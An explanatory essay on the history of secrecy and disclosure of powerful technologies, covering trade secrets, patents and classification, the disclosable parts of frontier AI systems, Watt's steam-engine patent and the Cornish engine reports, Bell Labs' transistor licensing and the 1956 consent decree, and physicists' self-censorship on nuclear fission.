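# Secrecy and disclosure of powerful technologies, from the steam engine to frontier AI

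## What can be kept secret, from whom and for what reasons

Technological secrecy means deliberately withholding details that others would need to build, use or judge a technology. Disclosure means publishing those details or giving them to outsiders. The two main reasons for secrecy have been to prevent harm and to protect an advantage over rivals, and they often coincide. The choice between secrecy and disclosure arose with steam engines in the eighteenth century, with nuclear fission just before the Second World War, and in the 1970s with public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. It now arises with frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time.

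A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam power, semiconductors and AI all qualify. Secrecy about such a technology has wider effects than secrecy about a single product. In the late 1800s the Coca-Cola Company kept its soda formula secret instead of patenting it (*Understanding Different Types of IPRs*), which stopped rivals from copying one drink. The details of a general-purpose technology serve thousands of purposes, nearly all of them harmless and a few dangerous. Software that imitates a human voice can read books aloud to blind people. Criminals have also used it to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*). Withholding the method would hinder both uses. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*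 (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) notes that much AI research produces very general capabilities, which makes it hard to pick out the dangerous projects at the start.

### Four forms of control

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Formulas, designs, manufacturing processes and computer code can all qualify under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). So can records of failed experiments, because a rival who learns of them can avoid repeating them, according to the *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The owner doesn't have to register a trade secret, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret and valuable, whether that is a week or decades. The law forbids theft, bribery, espionage and breach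 of confidence, but it allows a competitor to take a product apart to learn how it works, or to reach the same result through its own research. That competitor may then publish the result, which ends the secret for everyone, or patent it, according to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Owners can share a trade secret without losing it if the recipient accepts a duty of confidence, but publication destroys it. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The owner of a trade secret owns the ability to exclude others from the information, and loses that ability once others have the data. The Court thought it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use the data itself.

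A patent is a time-limited right to exclude others from using an invention, which a state grants in return for publishing how the invention works. That publication would end a trade secret, but the patent holder gets a stronger right than a trade secret owner has, because a patent applies even to someone who arrives at the same invention independently. The right usually expires no later than 20 years after filing, and then anyone may use the invention. In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court enforced the disclosure requirement. Amgen had identified 26 antibodies that help lower cholesterol and claimed the whole class of antibodies that do the same job, with two procedures for finding the rest. The Court unanimously held those claims invalid because the procedures were "little more than two research assignments" and did not enable a skilled person to make and use everything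 that Amgen claimed.

Applying for a patent is hard to reverse. Many countries publish applications before examiners decide on them, so an applicant who fails can end up with neither a patent nor a secret. Companies often patent a device but keep secret how they make it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US officials may order an inventor not to reveal an invention, and withhold the patent until they lift the order. The Federation of American Scientists counted 5,680 such orders in effect at the end of the 2016 fiscal year.

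Classification is a government's legal restriction on who may hold or pass on information, backed by penalties. The main American rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). To classify information, an authorised official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. The severity of that damage determines the level: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The official also sets an end date, by default ten years away and at most 25 in ordinary cases. Exemptions can keep records classified for 50 or 75 years, and the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer. A leak does not automatically end classification, though it would tend to end a trade secret. The order forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition, hide violations of law or avoid embarrassment. The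 Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) confirmed that the order was still in force in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). ISOO also disclosed that more than 1,200 appeals were awaiting the panel that makes the final ruling on declassification, over half of them because agencies had missed their own deadlines.

The order covers only information that the US government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so it normally doesn't apply to a private laboratory's own discovery. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain weapons information "born secret", meaning that the law restricts it from the moment anyone creates it. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this rule could apply to an AI model from which the public can extract such information.

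Voluntary withholding is a decision by researchers or a company, without legal compulsion, not to publish a result or its details. It can cover anything, binds nobody else, and lasts until the holder changes course, someone leaks the material or another group rediscovers the result independently. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible malicious use. A company that withholds a method for safety and guards it well will often hold a trade secret too, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether its motive is safety or commercial advantage. Whittlestone and Ovadya therefore want established procedures for such decisions, so that laboratories cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

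### The parts of an AI system and their possible recipients

A developer rarely faces a single choice between publishing a system and hiding it. It can disclose at least eight things separately:

- weights, the numbers a model learns in training; whoever holds them can run and modify the model;
- architecture, the design of the network, including its size and the way its parts connect;
- training data, the text, images and other material from which the model learned;
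- computing power used, usually counted in arithmetic operations (the EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵);
- training methods, the techniques and know-how that turn data and computing power into a capable model;
- test results, including scores on dangerous tasks;
- safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and training to refuse harmful requests;
- incidents, such as misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour.

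The ideas, code and weights behind an AI model each help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to those in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a result but couldn't discover it themselves. A new scientific idea helps experts who had almost reached it. Code helps people who lack the skill to write it from the paper, and weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

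Information about a technology can go to nobody, to everyone, or to groups in between, such as government, auditors and vetted users. A University of Washington team gradually widened access to Grover, a model it built in 2019 to generate fake news so that researchers could study it. Researchers first had to email for the weights of the larger versions, and several months later the team released them to everyone. Auditors are independent evaluators who examine a system under a duty of confidence. Some AI laws require publication but let a developer redact trade secrets, so the public sees less than the regulator can.

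A government that gets early access to AI models can keep parts of its own review process secret. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the law firm Paul Weiss noted that the benchmarks for deciding which models it covers will be classified. Semafor reported that the White House does not plan to publish the details of its evaluation framework. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping some technical detail of the benchmarks classified but stating openly which kinds of capability trigger a review, what evidence counts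 and how officials decide.

An invented case shows why the parts need separate treatment. Suppose a developer finds a training method that halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of skill, and the resulting model finds 80 of 100 flaws planted in test software. The developer can publish the score fairly safely. Software makers learn that they should look for flaws before attackers do, and the score reveals neither a usable flaw nor how to build the model. Rivals also learn that such a skill is within reach, so publishing the score still carries some risk.

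The developer has more reason to keep the method secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND Corporation study, describes such insights as compact, broadly applicable and easy to pass on. It reports that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so this method would equal roughly eight months of the whole field's progress. Once it leaked or was published, anyone with enough chips could use it to train a model for any purpose, without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could never take it back. The developer might therefore publish the score, show the test to an auditor in confidence and keep the method secret, much as OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave test scores but left out how the company had trained the model.

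Even an unpublished method is hard to keep secret. A company can store a model's weights on a few secured servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways methods can leak, including casual conversation.

### Reasons for withholding

Fear of misuse is most compelling as a reason for secrecy when a published result helps attackers and no cheap defence exists. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master-keyed locks. Shevlane and Dafoe see an even greater imbalance between attack and defence in nuclear engineering, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

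When the concern is national security, the adversary is instead a rival state with its own laboratories. Such a state may already be able to build a dangerous system, but only slowly. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a leaked training insight could therefore matter even if nobody could learn from it how to make a weapon, because it could save an adversary years of work.

Another argument for secrecy is that it can reduce racing between developers. A company with a comfortable lead can take time to test its systems, but if it publishes its methods, competitors catch up and everyone has reason to hurry. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that a rush to build advanced AI leaves minimal time for caution and makes problems harder to notice. They are describing a government-led race, but the same pressure can act on companies.

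Money is another reason for secrecy. An inventor who pays for years of research, including the failures, may never recover the cost if a rival can copy the result for free. Barnett and Scher observe that AI developers increasingly leave training insights unpublished for commercial reasons.

### Reasons for disclosing

Outsiders can check a developer or a regulator only if they can see what it has done. In the Monsanto case, the Supreme Court said that publishing safety data can be an effective check on the EPA's decisions. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* applies this point to models that companies use internally but have not released, because the public, policymakers and third-party auditors cannot see the dangers of those models.

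Computer security specialists most often justify disclosure as a means of defence. A software maker cannot repair a flaw it doesn't know about, but once told, it can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. In 2019 Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, used the same reasoning to justify releasing a text-generating model, arguing that researchers need access to such tools to guard against them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the analogy with computer security holds for much of AI, because a software update cannot stop people from trusting a voice that sounds familiar.

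Publication also helps further invention, because researchers can build on one another's results instead of repeating work that others have kept secret. Congress let later pesticide makers rely on safety data that Monsanto and others had already submitted, as long as they compensated those companies. It wanted to end costly duplication and make it easier for new competitors to enter the market.

The remaining argument is that people cannot consent to a risk, or refuse it, if they do not know about it. The Supreme Court noted that published pesticide data let the public work out the dangers of their own use. Someone who finds the danger too great can choose not to buy the pesticide. People exposed to a general-purpose technology often cannot opt out, so for them consent means having enough information to take part in a public decision about it.

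### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a steam engine, a cipher and a language model.

1. What was withheld? A design, a set of weights and the bare fact that something works are different secrets.
2. Who decided? It may have been an inventor, a company, a group of scientists or a state.
3. On what stated ground? The stated reason may differ from the effect, as when a safety measure also shuts out competitors.
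4. How long did it hold? The clock runs from the decision until publication, a leak or independent rediscovery.
5. What followed? The answer includes harm prevented or merely delayed, inventions that came late or never, and whatever would have happened anyway.

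## Steam engines and transistors: patents, shared data and compulsory licences

James Watt and Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, each patented a general-purpose technology, so neither could keep the basic idea secret for long. But they still controlled who could use it, and much of the practical knowledge of how to make it work. Both kinds of control later loosened. Cornish mine managers began to publish data on their steam engines in 1811, eleven years after Watt's patent expired. Bell taught other companies to make transistors in 1952, and a 1956 antitrust settlement opened its existing patents to almost everyone. Economists have tried to measure the effects, and they have much better data on the transistor than on the steam engine.

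### Watt's patent and the coal royalty

The first widely used steam engines pumped water out of mines. In Thomas Newcomen's 1712 design, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the resulting vacuum. The water also chilled the cylinder, so the engine wasted much of its coal reheating it at every stroke. In the 1760s James Watt, a Scottish instrument maker who was repairing a Newcomen engine, had the idea of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

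Watt received a patent in January 1769. In 1775 he and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, persuaded Parliament to extend it to 1800, which gave them 31 years in all. Edmund Burke spoke against the extension as an unnecessary monopoly, according to *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008), by the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine.

Watt's patent disclosed his engine only loosely, describing its principles in words without drawings. In the 1790s his opponents argued that an engineer could not build the engine from this description, much the same objection that defeated Amgen in 2023. One English court split evenly on the patent's validity in 1795, and another upheld it in 1799, a year before it expired.

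In Cornwall, Boulton and Watt mostly sold permission to build their engine and help with building it. They supplied drawings, a few precision parts and an engineer to supervise construction, and the mine bought the rest elsewhere. The mine then paid a royalty of one third of the value of the coal it saved compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work. To use invented figures, if the Newcomen engine burned 300 bushels of coal a day and the new one 100, the mine would save 200 bushels, pay Boulton and Watt the value of about 67, and keep the rest.

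Cornwall had copper and tin but no coal, so the offer was attractive. But the payments continued for as long as the engine ran and the patent lasted, and mine owners came to resent them. Some used illegal copies of Watt's design, according to the P2P Foundation's *Collective Invention of Steam Engines*.

### The Cornish engine reports

To calculate the royalty, both sides had to agree on how much work an engine did for its coal. Engineers called this measure "duty":

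duty = (pounds of water raised × feet raised) ÷ bushels of coal burned

An engine with a duty of 20 million could lift 200,000 pounds of water 100 feet by burning one Cornish bushel of coal, which weighed 94 pounds.

Engine efficiency did not rise sharply when the patent expired. Boulton and Watt's engineers left Cornwall, and the mine owners, who no longer had to pay the royalty, let standards slip for about a decade. In 1811 a group of mine managers asked Joel Lean, a fellow manager, to inspect engines and publish the results every month. *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which appeared until 1904, listed each engine's duty, main dimensions, working conditions and the engineer in charge.

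Any engineer could now see which engines performed best and how their designs differed. The participants lost little by sharing this information. Many investors held shares in several mines, so they gained when a good design spread. An engineer whose engines topped the table could expect more work. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built an engine at the Wheal Prosper mine that used high-pressure steam and let it expand in the cylinder, which saved coal. He did not patent it, and others developed the design further.

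The average duty in the reports rose from about 20 million in 1813 to about 48 million in the mid-1830s, a gain of about 140 percent. A mine could therefore pump the same amount of water with about 42 percent as much coal.

Boldrin and Levine give a higher figure, saying that fuel efficiency did not improve during the patent but rose fivefold between 1810 and 1835. A fivefold gain is closer to what the best engines achieved than to the average. In an 1835 trial, an engine at the Fowey Consols mine reached a duty of 125 million.

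The Open Source Initiative's *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* gives growth in duty of 3.8 percent a year from 1772 to 1813 and 8.5 percent a year from 1814 to 1852. These figures make sense only as the total gain divided by the number of years, which implies gains of roughly 160 and 320 percent. Compounded over 38 years, 8.5 percent would multiply duty 22 times, far more than Cornish engines achieved. The earlier period is also a poor test of Watt's patent, because it includes the improvement from his own engine and 13 years after the patent expired.

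### Did the patent hold steam power back?

Nuvolari (2004), in *Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, describes the Cornish mines as an example of "collective invention", the economist Robert Allen's term for competing firms sharing technical knowledge. Nuvolari argues that this sharing was a crucial source of innovation in early industrialisation, and that historians had neglected it because they focused on patents.

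Boldrin and Levine argue that Watt's patent set back the Industrial Revolution by a decade or two. They emphasise the lawsuits. When Jonathan Hornblower's rival engine, which they consider superior, went into production in the 1790s, Boulton and Watt took him to court. Boldrin and Levine also point out that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent and about 4,000 a year in the following 30 years, according to a summary of their argument in Cambridge University Press' *James Watt* (2009). But a growing economy with cheaper iron and more factories would have added engines faster in those 30 years anyway.

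The main dispute is over high-pressure steam, which made engines smaller and, in time, more efficient. It developed only after 1800, and many historians have blamed Watt's patent for the delay. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, attribute the delay instead to a widespread belief that high-pressure engines were too dangerous. They add that the patent may even have hastened the technology by giving Trevithick a reason to look for an engine that didn't infringe it.

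A high-pressure engine can release its used steam into the air, so it needs no condenser. According to *Intellectual Steam* (2010), a commentary on the dispute, Selgin and Turner also argue that the law of the time did not allow patents on general ideas, and that Watt's rights covered only a specific technology, the condenser. If so, his patent did not cover an engine without one.

*Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, a new archival study, also challenges the picture of Boulton and Watt as aggressive monopolists. It finds that they were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license other users. That finding is compatible with the mine owners' complaint, which was about the price.

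Watt's patent obstructed rivals who, like Hornblower, wanted to use a separate condenser. The evidence that it delayed high-pressure steam, let alone the whole Industrial Revolution, is much weaker. The evidence that sharing data improved engines is stronger, because duty rose after the reports began, not when the patent ended. But there was no similar district without reports to compare with Cornwall, and participation was voluntary, so owners of poor engines could stay out of the averages. Expensive coal would also have pushed Cornish engineers to save fuel whether or not they published. They could share their improvements freely partly because the patent had expired and they no longer needed a licence to alter Watt's design.

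### The transistor: six months of secrecy and a week's notice

A transistor switches or amplifies an electric current. Vacuum tubes already did both, but they were bulky, used a lot of power and often burned out. On 23 December 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain demonstrated a working transistor at Bell Labs, which kept the device secret for about six months while preparing its patent applications.

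Physicists at Purdue University had studied germanium, the material of the first transistor, since 1942. According to Bray (1997), they had already observed some of the relevant effects without understanding them, and Bardeen and Brattain feared that Purdue would discover the transistor too. This gave Bell a reason to file for a patent quickly. The Purdue group understood what it had seen only after Bell published, and nobody can tell how much longer Bell could have kept the secret.

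Bell also faced the risk that the armed forces would classify the transistor, which would have prevented the company from announcing it or selling it freely. Wartime secrecy orders had already delayed the publication of 27 patents from the same research group, according to *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021).

On 23 June 1948 the research director Ralph Bown showed the transistor to a group of officers and told them the press would see the same demonstration the following week. According to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999), Bown and Mervin Kelly, a senior Bell executive, deliberately informed the military without asking for permission. "They had to take action if they wanted to stop it," Brattain later recalled. Some officers favoured keeping the device secret until they better understood its uses, but none of the services acted,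 and Bell held its press conference on 30 June.

So the transistor was not classified, partly because Bell gave the officers a week to respond and treated silence as consent. Nothing in these accounts shows that the military weighed the benefits of publication and decided in favour of it.

### Two symposia with different contents

The announcement explained what the transistor was, and the main patents appeared in 1950 and 1951. Bell still knew far more than anyone else about how to manufacture transistors, and released that knowledge in stages.

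Bell held a symposium for nearly 300 guests at its laboratories in Murray Hill, New Jersey, from 17 to 21 September 1951. *1951 Transistor Symposium* (Bell Telephone Record, 1951), the company's account, lists more than 100 people from the armed forces and government agencies, nearly 100 from industrial companies, and representatives of about 20 universities. The military services had nominated their own people and contractors. The material was "restricted", so every participant had to be a US citizen or have military clearance.

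The lectures covered transistor physics and circuits for amplifiers, telephone equipment and computers. They taught the defence contractors who attended how to use transistors in weapons and communications, but not how to make them. An engineer from one contractor, Hughes, recalled in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that Bell shared its processing secrets only with companies that took a patent licence.

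The armed forces wanted secrecy, but they also wanted several suppliers, which meant that Bell had to teach other companies. *Crystal Fire #7* (2019), a blogger's notes on a history of the transistor, describes how these competing demands conflicted with Bell's commercial openness. Meanwhile, Bell had kept zone refining, a powerful method of purifying germanium, secret for almost two years. In zone refining, a narrow molten band moves along a bar of the metal and carries impurities towards one end.

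The second symposium, in April 1952, covered manufacturing. The Computer History Museum's *1952* reports that more than 100 people from 40 companies attended for nine days and toured the Allentown, Pennsylvania, plant of Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary. Bell's official history, cited in EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75*, counts 26 American and 14 foreign licensees. They included General Electric, RCA and Texas Instruments, then a small company. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, attended for Centralab. The museum also names Sony, but this is probably a mistake, because Nagler and colleagues found that Sony applied for a licence only in 1953 and received it in 1954.

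A licence cost $25,000, about $245,000 in 2021 money. Accounts differ on whether companies paid before or after the symposium. The fee was an advance on royalties, which Bell set at 5 percent of the selling price in 1950 and cut to 2 percent in 1953. The advance covered royalties on the first $500,000 of transistor sales at the 5 percent rate, or the first $1.25 million at 2 percent. Bell charged no royalty on transistors for hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work with deaf people.

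Bell had commercial and legal reasons to share the transistor. Jack Morton, who led its transistor development, expected the company to benefit from improvements that others made. AT&T's main business was telephone service, so it would gain from cheaper and better transistors, whoever made them. The US government had also sued in January 1949 to break up AT&T, and Kelly wanted to show that the company shared its inventions willingly. The licences were formally voluntary, but managers who feared a break-up were less free to refuse than other patent owners. Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore later credited the lawsuit with allowing an independent semiconductor industry to get started.

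### The 1956 decree and its measured effects

The government accused AT&T of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license patents. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell for military research, lobbied against a break-up. In January 1956 the parties settled through a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces.

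The decree imposed compulsory licensing, under which a patent owner must let others use its inventions on terms set by a court or government. Compulsory licensing is also among the current proposals for AI. Bell had to license all its existing patents royalty-free to any applicant except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had exchange agreements with Bell. It could charge a reasonable royalty for later patents. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. AT&T kept Western Electric and ownership of its inventions, a milder outcome than the public ownership that Congress had imposed on nuclear materials in 1946.

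Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied how the decree affected later invention. The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents. The researchers measured later invention by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. Inventors who built on a Bell patent had to cite it even when it was free to use, so citations can be used to trace the ideas they borrowed.

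Citations to any patent change as it ages, so a count before and after 1956 would mislead. The researchers therefore compared each Bell patent with patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. They used only Bell patents published before the lawsuit, in case the suit had changed what Bell chose to patent. The sample contained 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 comparison patents. The two groups received citations at nearly the same rate from 1949 to 1954, but the Bell patents received more in 1955.

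Without the decree, the average Bell patent in the sample would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. The decree added about 0.020 a year, an increase of 17 percent. Across all 7,820 patents, that comes to almost 1,000 extra citations over those six years. Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70 percent of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else.

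Citations to Bell's patents began rising a year before the decree, but AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing in mid-1954, so interested companies could have anticipated it. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and a fourth company with its own agreement gained nothing from the decree, and their citations to Bell's patents did not rise. This supports the view that the decree caused the increase, because these companies' citations should also have risen if Bell's technologies had simply become more popular.

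The decree had almost no effect in the industry the government had meant to open. Telephone equipment accounted for 42 percent of the freed patents, but nearly all the extra citations came from other fields, such as measuring instruments, audio and video equipment and motor vehicles. AT&T's operating companies provided most American telephone service, bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Competitors could now use Bell's inventions but had hardly any customers. Watzinger and colleagues kept this conclusion in the version published in 2020, reporting a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

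Bell built slightly less on its own patents after the decree, but the drop was smaller than the gain elsewhere. This result may not hold for companies that have to recover their research spending from patents. Bell was a regulated monopoly whose permitted profits depended on its costs, so it had little reason to cut research when it lost royalties. Citations are also an imperfect measure of invention, since patent examiners add some of them and a patent that cites another may not lead to a useful product.

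The decree was intended to spread knowledge, but it also gave Bell a reason to delay publishing some of its patents. Those published before the cut-off date in January 1956 were free to license, while those published later could earn royalties. Watzinger and colleagues found that from the first half of 1955 Bell's pending patents took unusually long to appear, which suggests that the company was holding them back.

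### Know-how that a patent licence leaves out

A patent licence is a promise not to sue. The patent describes the invention, but it need not contain everything a manufacturer has to know, such as how pure the material must be, which steps usually go wrong and how to recognise a bad batch. Some of this is what economists call tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and which people learn by working beside someone who already has it.

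In 1949, Hughes engineers tried to copy the transistor from Bell's published design and found it difficult. The company abandoned its programme on one variant after six months, according to SMECC's *Duplicating Ma Bell's Cooking*. After the 1951 symposium, Hughes signed a patent agreement with Bell and set up a team to learn the newer junction technology, helped by its good relations with Bell's specialists. Texas Instruments instead hired Gordon Teal, a Bell scientist who had improved the transistor's performance.

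Nagler and colleagues tried to measure how much the training mattered by comparing 72 of Bell's transistor patents with similar patents from other owners, before and after the 1952 symposium. Citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135 percent relative to the comparison group. Citations from companies that had attended either symposium rose by more than 600 percent, and those from the first licensees rose by more than 900 percent. Citations from companies that had neither attended nor taken an early licence still rose by 112 percent.

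The attendees' lead fits the idea that personal instruction helps, but doesn't prove it, because companies that already planned to work on transistors were the most likely to attend, and Bell and the military chose some of the guests. About two thirds of the extra citations came from companies that had not attended, because there were so many more of them. The size of the overall effect is also uncertain. The earlier study by Watzinger and colleagues, which used a broader set of transistor patents and a different comparison group, found an increase of 52 percent.

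The price seems to have mattered less than access. Citations to the transistor patents did not rise further when the royalty fell to zero in 1956. Interested companies had been able to buy a licence and instruction since 1952, at a price that even some small firms could afford.

Bell had also published much of its know-how in volumes of material from the symposia, which engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's Cookbook". Nagler and colleagues think these books helped people who had never visited the company.

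Cornish mines had depended on visiting experts in a similar way. A mine that paid Watt's royalty also got an engineer who knew how to assemble and run the machine. When those engineers left after 1800, the mines were legally free to use Watt's design but let their engines deteriorate. Readers of Lean's reports could not learn from them how to pack a piston or tend a boiler, but they could find out which engine in the district was performing best and who was in charge of it, so they knew where to go and ask.

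## Nuclear fission: from self-censorship to secrecy by law

When Bell Labs announced the transistor in 1948, it risked the armed forces making the device secret. With nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, scientists asked for secrecy before any government did. In 1939 a few physicists tried and failed to stop colleagues in friendly countries from publishing on fission. A second attempt, in the United States in 1940, succeeded. The Army took charge of the secrets during the war, and in 1946 Congress made nearly all information about atomic energy secret from the moment anyone created it.

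### Szilard's patent and the neutron count

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning that it might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Unlike Watt and Bell, who used patents to profit from inventions they described in public, Szilard used his to restrict the use of his work. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), scientists had no other way to do this.

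The patent neither hid Szilard's idea nor brought it to the military's attention. A study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace, summarised in *New report* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), could not establish which he had intended. The reaction he had in mind would not have worked, and leading British physicists suspected him of wanting money. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves, but his colleagues found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

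In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, could split uranium atoms. Splitting one atom releases very little energy by everyday standards. To produce a useful or destructive amount, each split has to set off others, which can happen only if it releases new neutrons.

The number of new neutrons mattered because many escape from the uranium or are absorbed by other atoms before they can split a nucleus. Suppose that 100 nuclei split at the start. If each split causes 0.9 further splits on average, fewer than one nucleus splits in the fiftieth round and the reaction dies out. If the average is 1.1, more than 11,000 split in that round. Physicists who knew how many neutrons each fission released could therefore judge whether a chain reaction was possible.

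### The French refusal

Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He told Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that they should keep work on it secret. "Nuts!" Fermi replied. Fermi doubted that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction and thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would work.

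On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the fission research in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might make bombs possible and said he might later send a cable proposing a halt to publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came in the following weeks, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

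The Columbia physicists had independently found the same result and estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay publication. When he saw the French paper, he argued that there was no longer anything to hide, but Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission.

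At the end of March Szilard's group cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival American group in Washington promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide important results from military experts.

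Joliot-Curie refused, cabling on 7 April that he wanted to publish. Weart reconstructs several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and thought they might not get money to develop it if others published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees at the edge of the Columbia group. Finally, an American news release had wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had already announced the French result, so the secret seemed to be leaking.

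Columbia gave up and released its papers. On 22 April the French group published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and perhaps had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded. But it could have hidden less than Szilard hoped. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) shows that the possibility of an atomic bomb was already common knowledge in 1939. Two groups had also detected the neutrons within weeks of each other. Only a few laboratories had the equipment for such an experiment, so a pact might have delayed the neutron count by months, but hardly by years.

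### How American physicists censored themselves in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In February 1940 Szilard held back a paper in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He also suggested paying young physicists who agreed not to publish, since they would be giving up the chance to build a reputation. In April he asked the US government's uranium committee for help. An admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves, and the government did nothing.

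That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and their result showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked him to keep it secret. In May Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

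On 15 June *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process Turner described but had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and the episode helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, win support for a review system. Breit chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. On his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His committee cleared the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a few researchers, promising to publish them later with their original dates.

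Within weeks the system covered all American fission research. It differed little from the plan Joliot-Curie had rejected, but German troops were now overrunning France, and the request came from a respected institution. Breit also needed only a few editors to cooperate, because nearly all important American physics papers went through *Physical Review*. Some papers stayed secret for years. Bernstein writes in *Secrets* that the discoverers of plutonium submitted two letters that the journal did not print until 1946.

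### Did the silence slow Germany down?

Later in 1940, German scientists mismeasured the absorption of neutrons in carbon and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Publishing the American figure could have corrected their mistake. Weart thinks this might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, also thinks the German programme might have developed quite differently.

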